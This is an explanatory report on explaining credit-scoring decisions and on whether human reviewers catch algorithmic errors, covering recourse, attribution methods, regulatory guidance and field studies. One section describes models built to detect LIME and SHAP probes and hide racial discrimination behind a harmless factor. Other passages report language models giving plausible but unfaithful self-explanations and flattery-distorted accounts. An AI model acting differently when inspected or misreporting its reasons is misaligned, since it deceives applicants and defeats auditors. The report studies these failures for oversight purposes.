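Seemingly minor choices by a modeller can leave people unable to get approved, whatever they change. Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a model on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, pushing some harder than others to use fewer inputs. The error rate hardly changed. But the strictest versions left some people with no way to get approved, and the median change that others needed to make rose from 0.20 to 0.39 on the study's measure. The cause was an input that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted. Recording only recent defaults would have restored a way to get approved.

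Another test left people under 35 out of the training data, because young adults are often missing from lenders' records. For the median young adult, the measured change needed for approval rose from 0.14 to 0.66.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls it "reasons without recourse" when a notice lists the factors with the largest SHAP scores but changing them doesn't lead to approval. It proposes scoring each factor by the chance that a random feasible change to it would bring approval. For the example applicant, debt and the missed payment would both score zero. These scores are useful, but a notice based only on them could omit the factors that actually lowered the applicant's score, which applicants are supposed to be told under the law. A lender that wants to give both the reasons and the available steps needs to state them separately.

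Good advice can also stop working when the lender retrains its model. Suppose hundreds of refused applicants halve their debt share by spreading their loans over more years. They owe as much as before and default more often than the model predicts for people with low debt shares. Once the model is retrained on their records, a low debt share will earn fewer points, and an applicant who spent a year following the letter may be refused again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a strict standard for avoiding this, under which advice that would have satisfied the old model must also satisfy the updated one, however much of the new data comes from people who followed it. Few lenders could guarantee that, but they could more easily promise to honour the advice in a letter for six months, or recommend only changes that actually make people more likely to repay.

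### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists whose jobs involve explaining models, and 21 said they often saw different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six popular methods, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for inputs close to one person's. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants than about criminal defendants, possibly because the loan data had more inputs. Disagreement over a neural network was similar to disagreement over a simple model, or worse. When they asked practitioners how they resolved these disagreements, 86% of the answers either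 gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

A more recent credit study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), found milder disagreement between explanation methods. For a complex model trained on 32,581 loan applications, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them in considerably different orders. The order matters when a letter to the applicant has room for only four reasons. The study also reports that income counted for some applicants and against others almost equally often. That is less worrying than the study suggests, because a high income should help and a low one should hurt.

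Some of the disagreement arises because the methods make different comparisons. One of the six, Gradient × Input, multiplies each input by the model's sensitivity to it. For a model like the example lender's, this is equivalent to comparing the applicant with someone who has no income, no debt and no missed payments. In that comparison, income helped the applicant by 1.2 points, while in the comparison with an approved borrower it hurt by 0.6. Anyone can check both numbers by hand. The comparison with an approved borrower is the sensible basis for a refusal letter, because comparing applicants with someone who earns nothing doesn't tell them anything useful.

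Tests of whether an explanation is faithful give conflicting results for the same reason. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Roughly, one test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the result, and another checks whether the result depends on them. The letter that names debt and the missed payment passes the first of these and fails the second. If the approved borrower had the applicant's debt share and missed payment, the score would be 1.0, so those two reasons are enough for a refusal. If the applicant had the approved borrower's debt share and no missed payment, the score would be 1.9, which is still a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender should justify its choice of test by the purpose of the notice. Lenders would still have some freedom, but they would have to write down which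 test they chose and why.

### Explanations that someone has arranged

Dishonest lenders can exploit this freedom. LIME and SHAP examine a model by having it score invented people, many of whom look like no real applicant. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detect the invented people. These models discriminate by race when scoring real people but use a harmless factor for the invented ones, so the explanation names the harmless factor. A lender would have to do this on purpose, and an investigator or an unhappy employee could find the trick in its code.

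*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) makes an argument that should worry regulators more. A complex model's decision has no single true explanation, so a company can, without any trickery, choose the defensible explanations that the customer will find hardest to contest. The example lender could choose the comparison with the typical applicant, so that every letter to someone with a missed payment blames the missed payment and the applicant never thinks to question the income figure. A rule that fixes the comparison in advance for every refusal would remove much of this freedom. A regulator could also ask for the model and recalculate the reasons in a sample of letters.

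The nonprofit research centre FinRegLab ran a large practical test of tools that lenders can buy, reported in Blattner and Spiess (2023), *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. According to FinRegLab, the researchers built lending models for the study and applied to them tools from seven companies, including Zest AI and H2O.ai, and several open-source tools. They checked, among other things, whether different tools gave consistent answers about the same model. FinRegLab concluded that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could make their use more consistent and responsible. These findings are encouraging but modest, and a lender still has to test a tool on its own model, because a tool that works on one model may do worse on another.

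### Language models as letter writers

Attribution software produces a list of numbers, which few applicants could use, so some lenders and researchers have a language model turn the numbers into sentences. In Pratama and Tseng's system, a small language model received the four main factors behind a prediction, with a sign showing whether each raised or lowered the risk. They instructed it to use only simple words and no figures. In one case they audited, the model reversed the direction of three of the four factors. The text read well, so a loan officer would have had no reason to doubt it.

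Their model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared several models on the same kind of task. The two small ones got the direction of a factor's effect right only 71–76% of the time, and the more expensive ones did much better. Many errors were "plausible falsehoods", statements that sound reasonable but contradict the numbers. In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but the models tended to write that it counted against them. Such facts are more common in some groups than others, so the errors also affected groups unequally.

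A refusal letter can be accurate and still leave out a reason the applicant needs to know. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) gave 20 language models the rules and facts behind refusals of benefits such as public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one case, a family had too much in savings and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. The model mentioned only the savings. If the family spent the savings and applied again, they would be refused again because of the house. The same can happen when an applicant breaks two of a lender's fixed rules.

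Arunkumar measured how often some change to the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal. Where several reasons applied, this was possible in 92–99% of cases for the five most advanced models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in 23–70% for small open models. When at least four independent reasons applied, even the advanced models averaged only 84%. Specific advice was less reliable. When 13 mostly small models addressed the applicant directly, following their suggestions exactly would have worked in 8–56% of cases, depending on the model.

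Arunkumar tested whether other language models could catch such failures by checking the letters. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the checking models approved 84–89% of the explanations and could barely distinguish useful ones from useless ones. A strong model did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The most reliable approach was to compute every reason from the rules and use the language model only to write them up. A lender with a scoring model can do the equivalent by changing the applicant's file as the letter suggests and rerunning the model before sending the letter.

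Explanations are harder to check when a language model makes the decision itself, as the AI agents that the fintech Klivvr expects to use might do, because there is no formula to compare them with. The lender can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is more text from the same model and may not match what drove the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested whether three language models' explanations mentioned the facts that most affected their answers, and found plausible explanations that did not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation, and that a model's tendency to please its user can distort what it writes.

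Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to related questions. But about 7% of the explanations from the most advanced models were highly misleading, meaning that every model trying to make a prediction from them got it wrong, compared with about 15% for two very small models. If 7% of the example lender's 400 daily refusals came with a highly misleading letter, 28 people a day would get one. This estimate is rough because the 7% comes from a different task, but it suggests that a lender shouldn't rely on a model's own account for the principal reasons in a letter. It would do better to change the facts in the file one at a time and record which changes reverse the decision.

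### What applicants understand

An accurate explanation still has to help the person who reads it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published an unusually large test of this, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). In it, 8,860 UK adults saw decisions on five invented credit applications. Two decisions were correct and three were wrong refusals. Participants had to accept or challenge each one and earned money for right answers.

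Everyone saw the applicant's true details and one of four explanations, chosen at random. The most basic listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. Another showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important they were and whether they helped or hurt. The other two combined parts of both, and one also gave the exact rule behind the decision.

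People who saw the basic list judged 82% of the decisions correctly. The other three groups did 3 to 7 percentage points worse, and those who saw the exact rule did worst. But all three were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

The effect depended on the type of mistake. In one case, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. More than 90% of people in every group spotted this, and highlighting the important factors helped slightly. In another case, the algorithm had ignored the applicant's income of £280,000. Of the people who saw the basic list, 51% challenged the refusal, compared with about 31% of those who saw the exact rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. They also suggest that extra information may make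 the mistake harder to notice.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations help in general. Participants also judged strangers' applications with the true details in front of them. A real applicant knows their own life better and cares more about the result, but may not have the facts set out in a table. Still, confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to judge a letter by asking customers whether they liked it.

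It also bears on the adequate letter in the previous section, which gave the figures, their sources and the cut-off. The figures and sources are probably the most useful for catching mistakes in the file. Giving the exact cut-off might make some applicants less likely to question the policy, but they can hardly plan their next steps without it.

People may do better at predicting a system than at judging it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a language model's explanation of one answer made people somewhat better at guessing how the model would answer a changed version of the question. It also made them more confident, this time with some justification. An applicant needs to predict the system to plan a new application and to judge it to contest a refusal, so a lender should test whether its letters help with both.

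### The case for a simpler model

A lender could avoid the difficulty of explaining a complex model by using a simple one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that any explanation of a complex model must be wrong for some people, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and the lender could use the explanation instead. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She also disputes that such models are much less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns such as income and debt, as most lenders' data do.

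Lenders reply that accuracy also protects applicants. If a simple model wrongly refused 25 people a day instead of 20, there would be 1,825 more wrong refusals a year, and a clear letter explaining the refusal does little to make up for losing a loan. Pratama and Tseng's review of past comparisons partly supports this. They find that groups of decision trees usually predict defaults better than standard simple models, by a margin they call material but not overwhelming.

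Their own results show how quickly the benefit can shrink, though. Their most complex model, which combined five others, ranked borrowers measurably better than any single one. But at the cut-off a lender would use, it caught only six more of 1,422 defaults than a well-tuned random forest, a common type of model that averages many decision trees, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. A random forest isn't simple either, so this doesn't settle the argument between Rudin and the lenders, but it does suggest that a lender should measure how much money a model would save and how many wrong refusals it would prevent before accepting one that is harder to explain. Wrong refusals will be harder to measure because they rarely come to light.

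One useful compromise is a model that gives each input its own curve and adds a few interactions between pairs. Nair and colleagues can split such a model's score exactly among its inputs with a small number of calculations. A lender can also require that more income never lowers a score, which makes the reasons easier to defend. Nair and colleagues built a neural network with constraints of this kind.

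A simple model removes the risk that the explanation misdescribes the model, and it makes a lender's dishonesty much harder to hide. The lender must still choose whom to compare the applicant with, as the three-input model showed. A simple model also doesn't guarantee recourse, since Ustun and colleagues found that some people had no way to get approved even when the model was simple and transparent.

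## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

In most of the hundreds of experiments on how people use advice from software, people corrected some of its mistakes, missed others and added new ones. Reviewers do better when they have information that the model lacks, and a refused applicant who complains can often supply it.

### Too much trust and too little

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors that come from automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A loan officer makes a commission error by signing the example applicant's refusal when a bank statement in the file proves that the applicant didn't miss the payment.

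Much of the early research was on pilots, who tended to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. In the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied on the system more when tasks were complex or time was short, which is a concern for an employee with 72 seconds per file. They showed less of this bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research showing that training and explicit instructions to check the system don't remove the bias. It also describes London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

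People can also trust software too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that forecasters often chose a human's predictions over those of a more accurate algorithm. They were especially likely to do so after watching the algorithm work, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A loan officer who has seen the model refuse one obviously good customer might start to ignore its sound refusals. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

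The type of task may explain some of the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis, where a person could discover the right answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do. Reviewing a loan involves both kinds of task, since an officer can check whether someone missed a payment but can only guess whether they will repay. If the pattern holds in lending, loan officers will tend to trust the file too much and the forecast too little, which would hurt applicants with errors in their records.

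### When a reviewer makes a good model worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely performance varied, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. On tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, such as approving or refusing, the shortfall was 0.27.

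Much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review used the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

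Even a fairly careful reviewer can cause more errors than they fix. Suppose someone at the example lender reviews all 400 daily refusals, catches half of the 20 wrong ones, and mistakenly overturns 5% of the 380 correct ones. That makes 10 good overrides and 19 bad ones. To avoid increasing the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to overturn no more than 10 of the 380 correct refusals, or 2.6%. This count treats a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad, but they may not be, and an applicant who loses a flat would weigh them differently from the lender.

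Most of the experiments in that review used older predictive software. The same researchers have since examined generative AI, which includes language models. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the figures. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Hardly any of these studies appeared in the 2024 review, so the agreement between the two reviews is strong evidence, although the researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage. More capable AI has not yet closed the gap, and it may be harder for a person to improve on a model that is right more often.

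### Professionals advised by a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would stop a system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which had two stages. In the first, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. In the lending version, each borrowed 100 units of game money, which grew to 300, and then chose how much to return. In the hiring version, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and a "fair" one that left them out.

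In the second stage, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some chose alone, some had advice from the fair model and some from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned the group advised by the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them the grade it gave each applicant for gender and nationality.

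The professionals followed both models to the same limited extent. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those who had a model earned no more than those who didn't. The models still affected which applicants they favoured. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic one, which favoured men and Germans, shifted their choices against women and Italians.

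Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because the professionals overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences. They resisted the model's good advice while adopting some of its bias. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Returning money in a game is only a rough stand-in for repaying a loan, so the effects may differ in size in real lending. But the people in the experiment were working professionals, and they received an explicit warning that few real reviewers get.

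### Evidence from real loans

One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated decisions in 2013 and randomly sent each application either to the software or to an employee. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about 2 million of these applications, which led to roughly 140,000 loans. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the employees' and had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower. In the published version, employees did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind on risky and complex ones.

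Some of the gap came from the employees' incentives. Car dealers take bids from several lenders, and this lender imposed extra conditions on high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Employees approved many risky loans just below that line, where they could offer a competitive price. After three years, the default rate in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the employees'. These results measure success for the lender. The software's loans carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, and the experiment can't show whether the software or the employees wrongly refused more people, because refused applicants have no repayment record.

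The employees in that trial worked without the model's advice. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied what people add to a model, working with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for firms that sell to them on credit. They gave a random half of 428 such firms, which together had nearly 500,000 customers, a slider for adjusting the recommended credit limit. The other half saw only the model's score and limit. The customers of firms with the slider later paid better and had better credit scores. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence, for which the model had the least information. Where rivals competed for the same customer, firms with the slider took on more risk and won more sales.

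*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) followed a Chinese small-business lender that had let AI make all its lending decisions from 2021. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI refused so many applicants that the company brought people back in 2023. A loan officer now reads the AI's report, which draws on more than 20,000 variables, meets the borrower online for about half an hour, and makes the final decision. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes to the AI's recommendations reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the money lent, although the officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases.

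The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved. Lenders rarely learn what would have happened if they had lent to the people they turned away, but these approvals showed the results of lending to applicants the AI would have refused. If most of these recommendations had been sound, overriding them should have cost the company much more than 0.5%. This inference depends on the researchers' estimate of what the money would otherwise have earned, and it applies only to the applicants whom an officer chose to approve.

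Chen and colleagues also found that the officers added more value when they recorded facts about the borrower's suppliers, help from family or the reasons for a lawsuit. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, when they had fewer approvals than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have wanted to meet weekly targets. They also did slightly worse during peak hours and in the half hour before dinner.

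*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the most encouraging trial, a field experiment whose results Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already highly accurate, but people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Their overrides reduced wrong refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often, which is consistent with the 10 good overrides and 19 bad ones.

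### Staff who overrode a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into the model, so some of the scores they saw were too high or too low. In a study of 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

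The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones they had seen. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations in the first group, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. When the correct score would have marked a report for mandatory investigation, the workers were about as likely to investigate it whether or not the faulty score was much lower.

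The workers were less good at resisting false alarms. If the system marked a report as mandatory, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. The workers investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory. The rate was lower, but still 57%, for reports that the fault had marked by mistake, though some of these may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

The workers compensated for bad data, which is also the problem for the example applicant, whose file may contain a missed payment that never happened. Because the researchers used the model's own corrected score as their standard, the case doesn't show whether workers could tell when the model misjudged a family whose data were correct. The workers also corrected individual cases without anyone realising that the system had a fault, so the county could have gone on showing wrong scores indefinitely.

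### What the better reviewers had

The clearest difference is whether the reviewers had information the model lacked. The hotline workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. The loan officers in Chen's study had talked to the borrower. The firms in Costello's study improved on the model only where it had little public information to use. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment saw the same few facts as the model, so they could add only their own opinions. A lender that asks an employee to reread the file the model has already scored is therefore using the least promising kind of review. The review is more likely to help if the employee can ask for a bank statement or call the applicant.

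Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before they see the model's answer, but the evidence for this is indirect. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk once they had seen a risk score, often without noticing. Someone who first sees the word "refused" may likewise look for reasons to refuse. The hotline workers had learned to judge reports before the county had any score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would have done as well. But Gaudeul and colleagues asked every professional to state their preferences before showing them any advice, and the professionals then overrode a fair model to follow those preferences. Judging first protects a reviewer's independence, which helps only if the reviewer's own judgment is good.

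Reviewers also need to find out how their decisions turned out. Several of the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they couldn't tell whether they or the AI had been right. In July 2024, Chen's company gave its officers a strong reason to care about outcomes when it began to count defaults on loans they had approved in the previous 12 months. After that, facts gathered from borrowers improved decisions more, and personal ties and Friday targets harmed them less, but fatigue and complicated applications harmed them more.

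Wrong refusals rarely come to light, so reviewers judged only on defaults soon learn that it is safest to agree with a refusal. Chen's company also counted loans approved, which encouraged its officers to approve more, but the targets caused a problem of their own.

### Do explanations help the reviewer?

Green collects experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. People also found a model's errors harder to detect when they could see inside it. These results contradict lawmakers' common assumption that reviewers who understand a model's reasons will spot its mistakes. In the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more with AI's help when it came with explanations.

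The newer finding is encouraging, but it compares people with AI to people without it. If explanations lead reviewers to follow a good model more often, their average performance rises even if they never catch one of its mistakes. The analysis also can't separate the effect of explanations from the effects of other features of the studies that used them.

The lending trials give more direct evidence. When evaluators in Wang's experiment could see the algorithm's main reasons, they didn't disagree with it much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. In Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators made better loan decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. An explanation seems to help mainly when reviewers have something to check it against.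 If an explanation cites a "missed payment in March" and the bank statement shows the payment was made, a reviewer with the statement will see the conflict immediately, while one who has only the explanation will probably find it convincing.

The hotline workers saw only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that if the workers had seen a list of factors, they might have noticed the fault much sooner, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The study can't show which would have happened.

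### The argument that oversight rules do harm

Green argues that people can be worse off with laws requiring human oversight than without them. He reviewed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found that the policies rely on people to do things that people mostly do badly. Bans on solely automated decisions apply to few systems, and an agency can avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. A right to ask for human intervention after a decision leaves it to people who have already been harmed to seek help. Giving officials more discretion doesn't reliably help either. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

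Green's larger objection is that the reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court relied on judges' freedom to depart from the score, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that never does is pointless. He also objects to regulators treating frequent overrides as a sign of real review, because the owner of a system that needs that many overrides should fix it or stop using it. The blame for mistakes shifts from the managers who chose the system to the employee who signed the decision.

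Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He wrote about governments, and a private lender has no public that could vote on its credit model. But a regulator could still ask a lender to test whether its reviewers catch errors it has planted in sample files. This test would be quite cheap and much more informative than a policy document about training.

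The evidence in this section supports Green on accuracy in most settings, especially where reviewers see only what the model sees. It doesn't support a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges the hotline workers as an exception, and Wang's later experiment provides another.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

Some defenders of human review don't rely on accuracy. One claim that *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies in the literature is that oversight creates accountability, because it makes a natural person responsible for what the system does. Green's point about blame is a serious problem for this claim. It makes little sense to blame a loan officer who has 72 seconds and can't change the cut-off. The claim is more convincing for people like Chen's loan officers, who met the borrower, could approve the loan and had to answer for the result.

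Another defence of human review is that it respects people's dignity. Green acknowledges that many people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm judge them, and accepts that some decisions need a person to weigh ethics and context. Suppose the example applicant really did miss the payment, during a week in hospital. Correcting the file would not help, because it is accurate. Someone has to decide whether the reason should count, and the applicant has a fair claim to put it to a person, even one who predicts defaults less well than the model. The claim is weaker when the refusal depends only on arithmetic, and it does not justify a reviewer who listens but cannot approve the loan.

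Human involvement also changes how customers respond, which can help or hurt them. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested investment advice with customers of a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say did not make the AI's advice worse and made customers more likely to follow it, which left them better off because the advice was good. If people also accept a bad refusal more readily when an employee has signed it, they would be less likely to complain, which is close to what Green fears.

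Most of this research is about reviewers who check a stream of cases, but an applicant's right to review usually begins with a complaint. Suppose that half of the 20 wrongly refused applicants complain, along with 30 of the 380 whom the lender rightly refused. A reviewer with the same skill as before would approve 5 of the 10 and mistakenly approve one or two of the 30, so most of the overrides would now be right. The reviewer would probably catch more than 5, because applicants who complain can send evidence that the model never had, but the 10 wrongly refused applicants who didn't complain would still have no loan. These numbers assume that people with good cases complain more often, which is plausible if the refusal letter gives the real reasons and unlikely if it doesn't.

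## How can review and override be made real?

In the EU, the UK and California, a company has far fewer legal duties to people if an employee really took part in the decision, so it has a reason to claim that one did. Courts and regulators have begun to test such claims by asking who the reviewers were, what they knew and whether they could change the decision. A lender can use the same questions to set up reviews that catch mistakes. It also needs a way to find the mistakes that nobody complains about, which are probably the majority.

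### Reviews that existed on paper

Uber closed several drivers' accounts because it believed they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact with the company, according to *April 2023*, a summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that tracks wages and labour law. Uber told them the decision was final and their accounts would not be reactivated, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

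The drivers sued, and Uber argued that people had been part of the process. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions. The court therefore treated the closures as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that would explain the decisions, a stricter position than the Court of Justice took two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Uber has since been fined €825 million, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links to automated decisions under Article 22.

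The same court ruled that day on a claim against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys. The court treated calculating a fraud score as an automated decision, eight months before the Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about credit scores in *SCHUFA*.

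A company can also fail because it can't prove that its reviews are real. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, uses software to select people for checks. It reported that the data protection regulator was concerned that human intervention after the selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to show that it was. A lender with conscientious reviewers but no records would also be unable to show that its reviews were meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance asks companies to record how a person was involved in each decision.

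Many companies may be making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making such decisions about job applicants, as the legal publisher Chambers reports. Surveys suggest that human review is more common. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a finding that 84% of organisations using AI check its outputs and 67% check them significantly. Only 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, though among large ones it was 10%. Because many companies describe their systems as "decision support", the ICO infers that a person is usually involved to some degree. But its conversations with employers suggest that this involvement is often nominal, and that companies' descriptions of their systems are weak evidence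 of meaningful review.

### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a draft of its practical guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and the final version in July. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, covers similar ground in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Like the ICO, both regulators want reviewers to have authority, competence, and enough information and time, and not to be penalised for disagreeing with the software.

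None of this binds a court, but the UK version will soon carry more weight because the ICO must now turn its position into a statutory code that courts must consider. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code will probably not take effect before 2027.

Reviewers have authority only if they are allowed to change the outcome and know how to do it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who sees at once that an alert about an underperforming employee concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to make changes in the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that job descriptions explicitly state the power to override, and that reviewers have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault. At the example lender, a reviewer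 who saw the same impossible missed payment in three files in one morning could then stop every refusal that relied on that batch of records. Without that power, staff can only correct the cases in front of them, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to know how to make the decision without the software. It also expects them to know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, which inputs matter most and how often it makes mistakes. If no single person can know both the subject and the algorithm, which is likely in medicine, the regulator suggests using a team. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train its reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

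The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that reviewers who can consider only what the software considered may add so little that the decision still counts as solely automated. A person can recognise a suspiciously large sum as a misplaced comma, or realise that an address field is empty because the customer's address is protected. Reviewers may need to contact the customer to find out. The customer may find this intrusive, so the regulator wants reviewers trained to know when it is worth asking.

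The regulators don't set a minimum time per case, because checking a photograph takes less time than judging a family's finances. The EDPS checklist recommends limiting the number of cases per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during reviews.

The last condition is the one a company is most likely to break without noticing. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it but rarely did. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, their handbook warned them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told staff not to correct the results "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared attention from above. According to the law blog Data Protection Report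 (2019), the ICO warned in 2019 that reviewers must feel confident they won't suffer for overriding.

A lender can easily make the same mistake if it asks reviewers to write a justification only when they disagree with the model. A tired reviewer will tend to agree, because that takes one click instead of a paragraph of writing. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort and give the lender the records that the Belastingdienst lacked.

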